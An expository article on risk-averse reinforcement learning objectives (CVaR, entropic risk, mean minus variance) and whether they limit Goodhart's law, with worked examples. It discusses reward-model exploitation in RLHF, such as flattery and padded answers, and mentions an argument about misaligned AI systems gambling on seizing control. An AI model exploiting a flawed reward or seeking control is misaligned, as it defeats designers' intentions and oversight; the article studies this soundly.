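# Risk-averse objectives in reinforcement learning: what they make an agent optimise, and whether they worsen or limit Goodhart's law

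## Rewards, proxies and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward, a numerical score for what it does. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, and as one stage in training the language models behind chatbots. In the standard form, the agent maximises the reward it can expect on average. A risk-averse agent instead maximises a number that drops when outcomes vary a lot or when the worst of them are bad. Risk-averse agents were first developed for uses such as health care and transport, where a good average does not make up for one disastrous run. People who work on AI safety are also interested in them because the reward is usually a flawed measure of what the designer wants, and risk aversion changes what an agent does with a flawed measure. They disagree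 about whether that change is an improvement.

### Policies, returns and two kinds of reward

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities with which one state follows another. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it gives a probability to each action. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return, R, is the total reward the agent collects in it. (Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value.)

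The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy can earn different returns on different runs. Each policy therefore produces a distribution of returns. The mean of that distribution is the expected return, J(π) = E[R], and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy π that maximises it.

All of this takes the reward function as given, but somebody has to write it down or learn it from data, and nobody knows how to do that perfectly for complex tasks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, the imperfect measure on which the agent trains. The most familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model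 to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model, which serves as the proxy. The reward model makes mistakes, and the language model learns behaviour that scores well because of them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery of the user and padded answers among the results. Such behaviour, which scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward, is called an exploit.

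### How more optimisation can lower the true reward

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed of British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam marks track knowledge fairly well until the stakes are so high that students cheat. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that as an agent gets better at earning the proxy reward, the true reward first rises and then falls. The phase in which the true reward falls is called overoptimisation.

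Researchers had good evidence for parts of this by 2023. Skalse and colleagues had proved in 2022 that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed against exploitation, whatever the environment. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had shown that true reward rises and then falls as language models are optimised against a proxy. It was still unclear how common this pattern was in reinforcement learning generally, and why reward rose and then fell.

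Karwowski and colleagues studied both questions in small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff to fall off, trees, and randomly connected sets of up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, from close to distant. They then computed policies for each proxy under increasing optimisation pressure, from near-random behaviour to the optimal policy for the proxy, and scored every policy by the true reward. They counted a drop if the true reward at full pressure was lower than at some earlier point, which happened in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, and real proxies are not random blends, so it does not estimate how likely a drop is in any actual system. The experiments do show that plain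 optimisation in a toy grid can produce the effect without any cunning by the agent.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy's occupancy measure η lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount. Each η is a point in a many-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. The expected return is J = η · r, where r is the list of rewards. Training on a proxy amounts to moving through the solid in the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest.

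A woman crossing a fenced field has been told to go as far east as possible, but her employer wants her to go north-east. In the open, every step east is also progress north-east. Then she reaches a fence that runs mostly south and slightly east. To keep moving east she has to follow it, and because each step takes her further south than east, she loses progress north-east. The fence has changed her direction, but the gap between her instructions and her employer's wishes is the same as before. Similarly, if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, training that starts inside the solid always raises the true reward at first. The true reward can start to fall only when the path hits a face and bends. Each new face is another chance to bend the wrong way, so more optimisation makes a drop more likely, as does a wider angle between the two rewards.

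The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training, provided the designer can set an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that return cannot fall under any reward function within θ of the proxy as long as each step gains enough proxy return per unit of distance, with a threshold proportional to sin θ. Stopping at that threshold prevented every drop in their experiments. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because the rule stops training when return might fall under the worst candidate reward function, even if it would keep rising under most of the others. The guarantee doesn't hold if the designer sets θ below the true angle.

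The remedy therefore takes substantial resources and requires a number that developers of large systems rarely have. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues still described reward-model exploitation as the bottleneck of RLHF.

### Four ways to score a gamble

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number to be maximised. The common ones come from finance and decision theory, where Markowitz (1952) proposed minimising the variance of a portfolio and Pratt (1964) analysed risk aversion through the shape of utility functions. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out four properties that a good measure should have. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gave a practical way to optimise conditional value-at-risk, one of the best-known measures. The formulas below use returns, whereas financial authors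 mostly write about losses, which they want to minimise.

Mean minus variance is the oldest and simplest:

E[R] − λ Var(R),

where λ sets how heavily spread counts against an option.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α = 0.1, nine episodes in ten do at least this well. Formally,

VaR_α(R) = the smallest x such that P(R ≤ x) ≥ α.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over that worst fraction. When returns vary smoothly, this is just the mean of all returns at or below the VaR. When single values carry lumps of probability, the worst fraction can end in the middle of a lump, and a more general formula (translated from losses to returns) takes care of it:

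CVaR_α(R) = max over c of { c − (1/α) E[max(c − R, 0)] }.

The expression in braces takes a threshold c and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. The VaR is a value of c that maximises the expression. Rockafellar and Uryasev valued the formula because it does not require finding the VaR first and because it works on random samples. They first assumed smooth distributions, then covered those built from scenarios and finite samples in a sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002).

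Entropic risk starts from utility, the decision theorist's scale for how much an outcome is worth to someone. Take an agent whose utility for a return R is 1 − exp(−βR). The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, so each further unit of return adds less than the one before, and a larger β (the risk-aversion coefficient) makes it flatten sooner. What sure amount c would this agent value exactly as much as the gamble R? That amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. Setting 1 − exp(−βc) equal to the average of 1 − exp(−βR) and solving for c gives

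entropic risk = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)].

*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) notes that entropic risk approaches the mean as β shrinks to zero and never exceeds the mean when β is positive. Economists call the preferences behind it constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Adding the same sure sum to every outcome doesn't change the agent's choices, so the agent doesn't take more risk as it gets richer. Letters and signs vary between papers, and some write 1/β where others write β. Of these measures, CVaR and entropic risk have had the most attention in reinforcement learning.

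### Steady and Risky

Suppose an agent can choose between two policies. Steady always returns 50, while Risky returns 100 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Every measure scores Steady at 50 because it carries no risk. Risky's score depends on the measure and on how cautious the designer makes it.

| Measure | Setting | Score of Risky | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 90 | Risky |
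| VaR | α = 0.2 | 100 | Risky |
| CVaR | α = 0.1 | 0 | Steady |
| CVaR | α = 0.2 | 50 | tie |
| CVaR | α = 0.5 | 80 | Risky |
| Mean minus variance | λ = 0.005 | 85.5 | Risky |
| Mean minus variance | λ = 0.025 | 67.5 | Risky |
| Entropic risk | β = 0.01 | about 84.1 | Risky |
| Entropic risk | β = 0.05 | about 44.9 | Steady |

In the CVaR row for α = 0.1, the worst tenth of Risky's episodes are the tenth that return 0. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth is half zeros and half hundreds, so the average is 50 and the agent has no preference between Risky and Steady. It chooses Steady when α is lower and Risky when α is higher.

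For entropic risk, the preference switches from Risky to Steady at a β of about 0.044. At β = 0.05, a return of 100 adds almost nothing to the average of exp(−βR), because exp(−5) is less than 0.01, while a return of 0 contributes 1. The failures are a tenth of the episodes but account for about 94% of the average. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by five, an agent with β = 0.01 behaves exactly as one with β = 0.05 did before, so it switches from Risky to Steady even though the task is the same.

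VaR does badly in the comparison, partly because it can ignore the size of a rare loss. If Risky's return of 0 is replaced with −1,000, its mean falls to −10 and its CVaR at α = 0.2 falls from 50 to −450, but its VaR at the same α is still 100. VaR can also penalise diversification, which is largely why it fails the test of Artzner and colleagues and CVaR passes. With the original return of 0 and α = 0.15, a single Risky has a VaR of 100, but two independent copies together also have a VaR of only 100, because the chance that at least one of them fails is 19%.

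Mean minus variance can lower an option's score when the option improves. With λ = 0.05, Risky scores 45. Doubling its prize to 200 makes no episode worse and nine in ten much better, but the score falls to 0 because the variance quadruples. CVaR and entropic risk never do this. The fault does not appear when returns are normally distributed, because entropic risk then equals the mean minus β/2 times the variance exactly. Hahami and colleagues use this equality for uncertain rewards. Risky's returns are far from normal, so the two measures can disagree. The two mean-minus-variance rows in the table use λ = β/2 for the two values of β, and at the higher β, mean minus variance picks Risky while entropic risk picks Steady.

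The trade-off between average return and spread also appears when an agent has to learn its policy. In *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) had a program divide money among 30 simulated assets, where the better-paying assets were also more volatile. As they raised β in steps from 0.1 to 10, the returns varied less at each step, and their average fell.

### The question and three views of it

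If the reward is right, an agent that picks Steady gives up 40 per episode on average. Suppose, though, that Risky's return of 100 comes from an exploit and is worth nothing by the true reward, while Steady's 50 matches the true reward. Then Steady is the better choice, and a cautious agent picks it. But the formulas don't require exploits to be risky. An exploit that returned 100 every time would beat Steady at any α and any β. So it is an open question whether maximising a risk-averse summary of the proxy reward, rather than its mean, worsens or limits Goodhart's law.

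One view is that risk aversion guards against errors in the reward, because an agent that marks down options whose reward is uncertain, as Hahami and colleagues propose, will avoid many options that score highly by mistake. A sceptical view is that the risk-adjusted score is another proxy, which strong optimisation will corrupt like any other. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a separate case for aversion to risk over resources such as money and computing power. It argues that an AI system with goals its developers never intended would be easier to bargain with if it preferred a likely, modest payment to a gamble on seizing control.

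## What CVaR and entropic objectives actually maximise

The three views disagree about what risk aversion does to a flawed reward, so it helps to know what a risk-averse agent maximises. CVaR and entropic risk can each be rewritten as an ordinary expected value with either the reward or the probabilities altered, and both versions give every policy the same score. In the first version, the agent behaves as if large returns were worth less than their face value. In the second, the reward is unchanged, and the agent behaves as if bad outcomes were likelier than they are.

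### CVaR puts a cap on the return

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, translated to returns, was

CVaR_α(R) = max over c of { c − (1/α) E[max(c − R, 0)] }.

The term max(c − R, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the return misses the threshold c. If R is below c, the shortfall is c − R. If R is above c, the shortfall is zero, which is c − c. Either way it equals c minus the smaller of R and c:

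max(c − R, 0) = c − min(R, c).

Substituting this into the braces and collecting the terms in c gives

(1/α) E[min(R, c)] − ((1 − α)/α) c.

The policy affects only the first term, so for any fixed c, the agent maximises E[min(R, c)], the expected return when every return above c is counted as c. With c = 50, an episode that returns 1,000 counts as 50.

At α = 0.1, an agent maximising CVaR has no preference between a policy that always returns 50 and one that returns 50 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 1%. Both policies have a VaR and a CVaR of 50, although the second has a mean of 59.5. They would still tie if the chance of returning 1,000 were as high as 90%, because the worst tenth of episodes would still return 50.

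Such ties also occur in larger problems. In *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) showed that several policies can share the best possible CVaR but have different averages. They broke the tie by choosing the policy with the best average. This improved the average while keeping the CVaR optimal in all four simulated domains they tested, including a road network with journey times based on real traffic sensors. Without such a tie-breaker, an agent maximising CVaR has no reason to prefer an average of 905 to an average of 50.

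The designer chooses α, but the cap depends on which policies are available. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) proved that if the cap c equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, then any policy that maximises the capped return also has the best CVaR. They built a training method on this result. With the wrong cap, the wrong policy can score highest. At α = 0.1, Steady has a VaR of 50 and a better CVaR than Risky. With the cap at 50, Steady scores 50 and Risky scores 45, which is the right order. With the cap at 100, Steady still scores 50 but Risky scores 90.

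Because the cap moves, CVaR gives no protection against an exploit that works every time. If the exploit returns 1,000 in every episode, its VaR is 1,000, so the cap rises to 1,000 and the objective counts the full return. If it returns 1,000 in only one episode out of 100 and 50 in the rest, the cap is 50 and the rare 1,000 adds nothing to the objective.

### Entropic risk bends the return

Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent of the utility 1 − exp(−βR), so the agent ranks policies by their average utility. This utility levels off gradually as R rises, with no sharp cap. At β = 0.05, returns of 0, 50 and 100 have utilities of 0, 0.918 and 0.993. Steady therefore averages 0.918 and Risky averages 0.9 × 0.993, or 0.894, so the agent picks Steady.

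No return, however large, has a utility above 1, which acts as a soft cap on how much a rare, large return can add to the entropic score. If a policy guarantees a fixed return and adds a bonus with probability p, the bonus can raise the score by at most −(1/β) log(1 − p). At β = 0.05 and p = 0.01, that is about 0.2. The policy that usually returns 50 but returns 1,000 once in 100 episodes scores 50.2, and would score the same if the 1,000 were a million.

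For small β there is a more familiar way to read the objective. Expanding the logarithm gives

entropic risk = E[R] − (β/2) Var(R) + (β²/6) E[(R − E[R])³] − …

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) uses the first two terms to explain how β sets the weight on variance. In the paper's notation, a cautious agent has a negative β. The third term measures how lopsided the returns are. It lowers the score of a policy with rare disasters and raises the score of one with rare windfalls, even when the two have the same mean and variance.

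For Risky, the third moment is −72,000. At β = 0.01 the three terms give 90 − 4.5 − 1.2 = 84.3, close to the exact 84.1. At β = 0.05 they give 90 − 22.5 − 30 = 37.5, while the exact score is 44.9, and adding the fourth term makes the estimate worse. *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues, 2021) cuts the series off after the variance so that each policy's mean and variance can be stored and reused on new tasks. This approximation is reasonable for a mildly cautious agent but poor for a very cautious one with lopsided returns.

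The capped return and the exponential utility belong to one family, which Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treat together with mean minus variance. Every member splits the return into a sure amount b and a remainder R − b, and applies a utility curve u to the remainder:

score = max over b of { b + E[u(R − b)] }.

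*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives the curve u for each objective. For CVaR, u is a straight line with slope 1/α below zero and is flat above zero. For entropic risk, u(x) = (1/β)(1 − exp(−βx)). For mean minus variance, u is the parabola x − λx² up to its peak and is flat beyond it.

Doubling Risky's prize lowered its mean-minus-variance score. The flat stretch fixes this, so with λ = 0.05 the score now stays at 45 when the prize doubles.

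### The same scores from changed probabilities

Now suppose the returns stay the same, but an opponent changes the probabilities of the outcomes to make the agent's expected return as low as possible. The opponent may not multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α.

The opponent's best plan is to start with the worst outcome, raise its probability to the limit, go on to the next worst, and stop when the new probabilities add up to 1. This happens exactly when the opponent has gone through the worst fraction α of the original distribution, because α × 1/α = 1. Every better outcome gets probability 0. The expected return under the new probabilities is thus the average over the worst fraction α, which is the CVaR:

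CVaR_α(R) = min over Q of E_Q[R], where Q gives no outcome more than 1/α times its original probability.

At α = 0.2, the opponent can multiply each outcome's probability by up to 5. It raises Risky's probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.5, which lowers the expected return to 50, the same as Risky's CVaR in the earlier table. At α = 0.1, the opponent can make failure certain, so Risky's expected return is 0.

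Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, base their training methods on a general theorem about such opponents. It concerns coherent measures, the ones that have the four properties of Artzner and colleagues. For returns, the properties are:

- A policy that does at least as well in every outcome scores at least as high.
- Adding a sure sum to every outcome adds that sum to the score.
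- Doubling every return doubles the score, and likewise for other multiples.
- Splitting a stake between two gambles scores at least as well as the weighted average of their separate scores.

By the theorem, a measure is coherent if and only if it equals the worst expected return over some set of allowed distributions. CVaR is coherent, but *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that entropic risk is not. Entropic risk fails the requirement that doubling every return doubles the score. At β = 0.05, doubling both of Risky's returns raises its score only from 44.9 to 46.0.

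Entropic risk still has an opponent, but one who plays under a different rule. This opponent may choose any probabilities for the outcomes that can occur, and pays a charge for moving away from the original ones. The charge is the KL divergence, KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)], divided by β. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they are the same. Noorani and colleagues state the resulting identity, which with a positive β for a cautious agent reads

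entropic risk = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }.

The opponent can lower the expected return by moving probability towards low returns, but this increases the penalty. By calculus, the sum of the two is smallest when each outcome's new probability Q is proportional to its old probability P times exp(−βR). Then log(Q/P) equals −βR − log E[exp(−βR)]. Dividing by β and averaging over Q gives the penalty, −E_Q[R] − (1/β) log E[exp(−βR)]. Adding the expected return E_Q[R] cancels the first term and leaves the entropic risk, −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)].

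At β = 0.05, Risky's failures made up about 94% of the average of exp(−βR), so the opponent gives failure a probability of about 0.94. Under these probabilities, Risky's expected return is only 5.7. Adding the charge of 39.2 gives the entropic score, 44.9.

A CVaR agent at α = 0.2 values Risky exactly as an ordinary agent would if failure had probability 0.5. An entropic agent's score also includes the charge, so at β = 0.05 it does not value Risky at 5.7, the expected return under the changed probabilities. The charge can also affect which option the agent picks. At β = 0.04, the changed probability of failure is 0.86 and Risky's expected return under it is 14, far below Steady's 50, but the agent still picks Risky because its score including the charge is about 54. The changed probability of failure measures how much the agent gains from small improvements in Risky's failures. At β = 0.05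 it is 0.94, so one extra unit of return in those failures raises the score by about 0.94, while one extra unit in Risky's successes raises it by about 0.06. For an agent that maximises the mean, the figures are 0.1 and 0.9.

The opponent changes the probabilities separately for each policy, so the changed probabilities are also not the agent's beliefs about the world. Suppose it rains on half of all days. An umbrella stall earns 100 on wet days and nothing on dry ones, and an ice-cream stall does the reverse. With α = 0.5, a CVaR agent scores the umbrella stall as if it never rained and the ice-cream stall as if it always did, so each scores 0. A stall that divides its stock equally between the two earns 50 whatever the weather, so it scores 50, and no single probability of rain would produce all three scores.

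Planning against the opponent does protect the agent if the real probabilities differ from the ones it trained on. Suppose Risky fails in 20% of episodes rather than 10%. This doubles the probability of failure, which is the most the rule allows at α = 0.5. The true mean is then 80, equal to the CVaR. For entropic risk, the expected return under any other distribution Q is at least the score minus KL(Q‖P)/β. At β = 0.01 this guarantees 84.1 − 4.4 = 79.7, slightly below the true mean.

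Noorani and colleagues tested this kind of protection on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. They trained agents with a pole of length 0.5 and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent trained on average reward did much worse when the length changed, and the agent trained on the exponential objective held up better. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) similarly links CVaR to protection against errors in the model of the environment. Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues write in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) that the CVaR link was known only for tasks of finite length, whereas the exponential objective protects against any shift of limited KL divergence in tasks that never end.

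All of this concerns errors in the probabilities. The opponent cannot change an outcome's return or give weight to an outcome that had probability zero. To guard against errors in the reward, a designer has to apply the same formulas to a distribution over possible rewards, as in the first of the three views.

### Rare prizes and rare disasters

CVaR and entropic risk agree at their extremes. CVaR is the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst outcome as α approaches 0. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that entropic risk also runs from the mean, as β approaches 0, to the worst possible outcome, as β approaches infinity. Between these extremes, the two can differ enormously. Each policy below returns 50 except where stated.

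| Policy | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Entropic risk, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 in 1% of episodes | 59.5 | 50 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 in 90% of episodes | 905 | 50 | 96.1 |
| 0 in 1% of episodes | 49.5 | 45 | 47.9 |
| −1,000 in 1% of episodes | 39.5 | −55 | −907.9 |
| −1,000 in one episode per million | 50.0 | 50.0 | −723.7 |

CVaR does not increase when returns outside the worst tenth of returns improve, whereas the entropic objective increases with every improvement, though by an amount that shrinks quickly as returns grow.

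The larger differences are at the bottom of the table. At α = 0.1, CVaR can multiply the probability of a disaster by at most 10, so a one-in-a-million chance of a −1,000 return lowers the score by only about 0.01. Entropic risk has no such limit. At β = 0.05, a return of −1,000 contributes exp(50), a 22-digit number, and dividing it by a million still leaves 16 digits. The agent would rather take a guaranteed return of −700 than face that one-in-a-million chance. At β = 0.01, though, the same policy scores 46.4.

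Suppose the reward model is a flawed proxy that wrongly assigns a hugely negative value to a rare, harmless state. Under entropic risk, that one error can determine most of the agent's behaviour. Under CVaR, the factor 1/α limits the error's effect, at least while the state stays rare. Wrongly assigning a hugely positive value to a rare state has little effect on either score.

### Why no ordinary reward function does the same job

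A risk-averse agent behaves as if its returns were capped or bent by an exponential curve, but we generally can't describe what it pursues with an ordinary reward function. In reinforcement learning, such a function is Markov, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, whereas the cap and the curve apply to the total return.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, then the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. A second Markov reward function therefore cannot reproduce a curved utility of the first one's returns, such as exponential utility or the logarithmic, power and quadratic utilities that economists use to model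 risk aversion.

An example shows why. The best available action earns 1 per step, the worst earns 0, and the agent can mix them in any sequence. With γ = 0.5, the best action adds 1 to the return at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. Choosing between the two actions at each step is like writing a number in binary, so the return can take any value from 0 to 2. A larger γ also leaves no gaps in the range of possible returns. Any second Markov reward function gives these two actions fixed rewards of its own, so its return is also a weighted count of how often each occurs. The second return is therefore a straight line when plotted against the first, but exponential utility would need a curve.

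No Markov reward reproduces the capped return either, as long as some returns lie below c and others above it. The theorem does not cover this case, because capping creates ties between sequences that the original reward ranks differently, but the same plot shows this. The capped return rises in a straight line until it reaches c and is flat from there on, so the plot has a kink and cannot be a single straight line.

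Skalse and Abate's result has several conditions. One is that γ is at least 0.5, which they do not know to be necessary but which almost always holds in practice. A more serious restriction is that the theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including ones that are impossible in a given environment. If an environment branches like a tree, there is only one route to each state, so the state determines everything earned on the way there. A designer can then build any curve into the rewards at the ends of the branches. The choice between Steady and Risky is such a tree. If the rewards are changed to 0.918 for Steady, 0.993 when Risky succeeds and 0 when it fails, an ordinary agent makes the same choice as an entropic agent with β = 0.05 makes under the original rewards. However, the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the new reward no longer induces the same behaviour in a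 different environment.

Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. If only the best policy matters, and it always takes the same action in a given state, finding a suitable reward is trivial. A reward of 0 for the action the policy takes and −1 for any other makes that policy optimal, but only restates the policy.

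Their intuition for the theorem is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. This fits CVaR well. With a cap of 50, an agent that has collected 45 can gain at most 5 more from any gamble, while one that has collected 10 can gain up to 40. The intuition fits entropic risk less well. Gimelfarb and colleagues note that in tasks with a fixed number of steps, the best entropic policy depends only on the current state and the time. This is because exp(−β(past + future)) equals exp(−β × past) times exp(−β × future), so past rewards scale every option by the same factor and don't change which is best. However, the entropic objective still multiplies the contributions of the steps, whereas ordinary rewards can only be added.

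For CVaR, it is enough to make the running total part of the state. Mead and colleagues write the altered reward for step t as

min(R_t, c) − min(R_{t−1}, c),

where R_t is the total so far. Over an episode these rewards add up to the capped return. With c = 50, a step that earns 10 counts as 10 if the agent had 20 before, as 5 if it had 45, and as 0 if it had 50. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) tracks the distance left to the threshold instead, and shows that this one number is all the history a CVaR agent needs. Wang and colleagues extended the approach to the whole family of measures with a sure amount and a utility curve. They checked it in a small problem where every policy without memory provably fails, and their algorithms learned the best policy.

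A risk-averse agent's goals are therefore hard to infer from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that most algorithms for learning rewards from behaviour fit a Markov reward function. Suppose a CVaR agent picks up coins until it reaches its cap and then walks past them. A fitted reward that leaves out the running total has to give a coin the same value in both situations, probably one between its values before and after the cap. Including the running total fixes this, but we still can't tell from the agent's choices whether it places little value on large returns or gives extra weight to bad outcomes, because the capped or bent return and the changed probabilities lead to identical scores.

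## How the objective shifts during an episode and in training

The coin collector that walks past coins after reaching its cap has a fixed objective, but its attitude to risk changes with its running total. At different points in one episode, a CVaR agent can gamble freely, play safe and become indifferent to further reward. In training, the standard method for CVaR learns only from the agent's worst episodes, so it can miss the behaviour it is supposed to find.

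### Below, near and above the cap

Suppose the cap is 50, and the agent can either take a sure 20 or toss a coin for 60 or nothing. The toss is worth 30 on average. If the agent's running total is −50, a win brings it only to 10, so the cap makes no difference. The toss gives an average total of −20 and the sure option gives −30, so the agent tosses the coin, as a risk-neutral agent would. If the running total is 20, a win brings it to 80, which counts as 50. The toss now scores 35 on average and the sure option 40, so the agent takes the sure 20. At 50 or above, both options score 50 and the agent has no preference.

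An agent that has fallen far behind therefore becomes risk-neutral. It never becomes risk-seeking, because capping the return cannot make a gamble worth more than its average return.

An agent's indifference above the cap can lead to large losses of reward. If rewards are never negative, nothing the agent does after reaching the cap affects its score. If losses are possible, an agent with a total of 1,050 has no reason to keep the 1,000 above the cap. What it does depends on how the algorithm breaks ties.

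Rigter and colleagues break ties between policies with the same CVaR by choosing the one with the best average. They examined what happens without this tie-breaker in a planning method from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, which uses the opponent who changes the probabilities. A lucky outcome may take the agent to a state to which the opponent gave probability zero. The opponent's changes are no longer limited there, so the agent prepares for the worst possible outcome for the rest of the episode. In their small example with α = 0.1, this happens in 90% of episodes, and the extra caution does not improve the CVaR. Their own method also starts out cautious, but it maximises the average once a bad run could no longer affect the CVaR.

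### A plan the agent would not make again

Consider an agent with α = 0.1. With probability 0.95 it ends the episode with 50. With probability 0.05 it loses 50 and then chooses between a sure 50 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. These are the payoffs of Steady and Risky, but the choice now comes after a loss.

| Option after the loss | Final total | CVaR judged from the start | CVaR judged at the choice |
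|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 50 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Gamble | 50 (probability 0.9) or −50 | 45 | 0 |

The last column counts only the rewards still to come. If we count all rewards from the start of the episode, the sure option gives a total of 0 in 5% of episodes and 50 in the rest, so the worst tenth is half zeros and half fifties and averages 25. With the gamble, only 0.5% of episodes end at −50 and all the others end at 50. The worst tenth averages (0.005 × (−50) + 0.095 × 50)/0.1 = 45, so the best plan is to gamble.

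Suppose the loss has happened and the agent applies CVaR afresh, with the same α. The gamble now scores 0, as Risky did, because failed gambles make up all of the worst tenth of the episodes that reach this choice, whereas they made up only a twentieth of the worst tenth of all episodes. The agent therefore takes the sure 50. This is called time inconsistency. The agent makes a plan and later prefers to do something else, although it has learned only that it has reached a point the plan allowed for. If it acts on this new preference, its policy has a CVaR of 25 instead of 45.

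An agent that remembers its cap avoids this problem. With a cap of 50 and a running total of −50, neither result of the gamble goes above the cap, so the agent compares averages and gambles as planned. An observer who sees only the choice might conclude that the agent has stopped being risk-averse.

*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares three ways to apply CVaR over time. Under static CVaR, which the paper calls precommitted, the agent applies the measure once, to the whole return, and sticks to the resulting plan. A "fixed" agent applies it afresh to the future at every decision, and so takes the sure 50 in the example. A nested agent also applies it at every step, but takes its own later evaluations into account when it plans. Only the fixed agent is time-inconsistent.

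A static agent can also stick to its plan by adjusting its α during the episode. The adjusted level is the probability, given everything so far, that the episode will end in the worst fraction of all episodes, as set by the original α. After the loss in the example, every episode on the unlucky branch is among the worst tenth, so the level rises from 0.1 to 1 and the agent becomes risk-neutral. The level falls after good luck.

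Gagne and Dayan simulated this in a grid with a lava pit along the bottom edge, where the agent's movements were partly random. The static agent took a fairly risky route at first and then, having survived, kept further from the pit. They call this an inverted "house money" effect, because gamblers are known for doing the opposite and taking more risks with their winnings. The static agent was not yet indifferent, because falling in would still have ruined the episode. The nested agent was much more conservative and went straight to the top of the grid before crossing.

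### Nested risk and its pessimism

For three steps with rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, the nested score is

CVaR_α[ r₁ + CVaR_α[ r₂ + CVaR_α[ r₃ ] ] ].

The nested agent applies CVaR to the last step, adds the result to the reward of the step before, applies CVaR again, and repeats this back to the start. In the earlier example, it scores the gamble at the moment of choice, prefers the sure 50, and plans from the beginning to take it. It never has to change its plan, but its policy has a static CVaR of only 25.

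Nested CVaR's pessimism can also compound across stages. Gagne and Dayan consider a series of independent stages that each pay 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of a stage's outcomes are all losses, so each stage scores −1 and three stages score −3 under nested CVaR. An episode returns −3 only if all three stages are losses, which happens once in 1,000 episodes. Static CVaR at the same α is about 0.4. Over ten stages, the average return is 8 and static CVaR is about 4.3, but nested CVaR is −10, a result that occurs once in ten billion episodes. The two differ because the opponent may multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most 10 under static CVaR, but by up to 10 at every stage under nested CVaR.

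Nested CVaR can also be less pessimistic than static CVaR. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the agent earns a single reward of 1 at the end of a series of steps, and each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode early. At α = 0.1, the nested agent treats that 5% as 50%, so it values the reward at 0.5 from one step away, 0.25 from two and 0.125 from three. But the real chance of failing within three steps is about 14%, so the worst tenth of episodes are all failures and the static CVaR is 0. Mead and colleagues describe nested CVaR as hard to interpret and liable to make an agent either too conservative or too optimistic. The effect of setting α = 0.1 at every step depends on how many steps the task has and how the risks combine, so doing so is not the same as optimising the average of the worst tenth of episodes.

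### Discounting weakens entropic risk aversion

Entropic risk has no such conflict in tasks without discounting, because past rewards don't affect the agent's choices. At β = 0.05, the agent prefers the sure 50 both from the start and after the loss. The static and nested versions are also the same without discounting.

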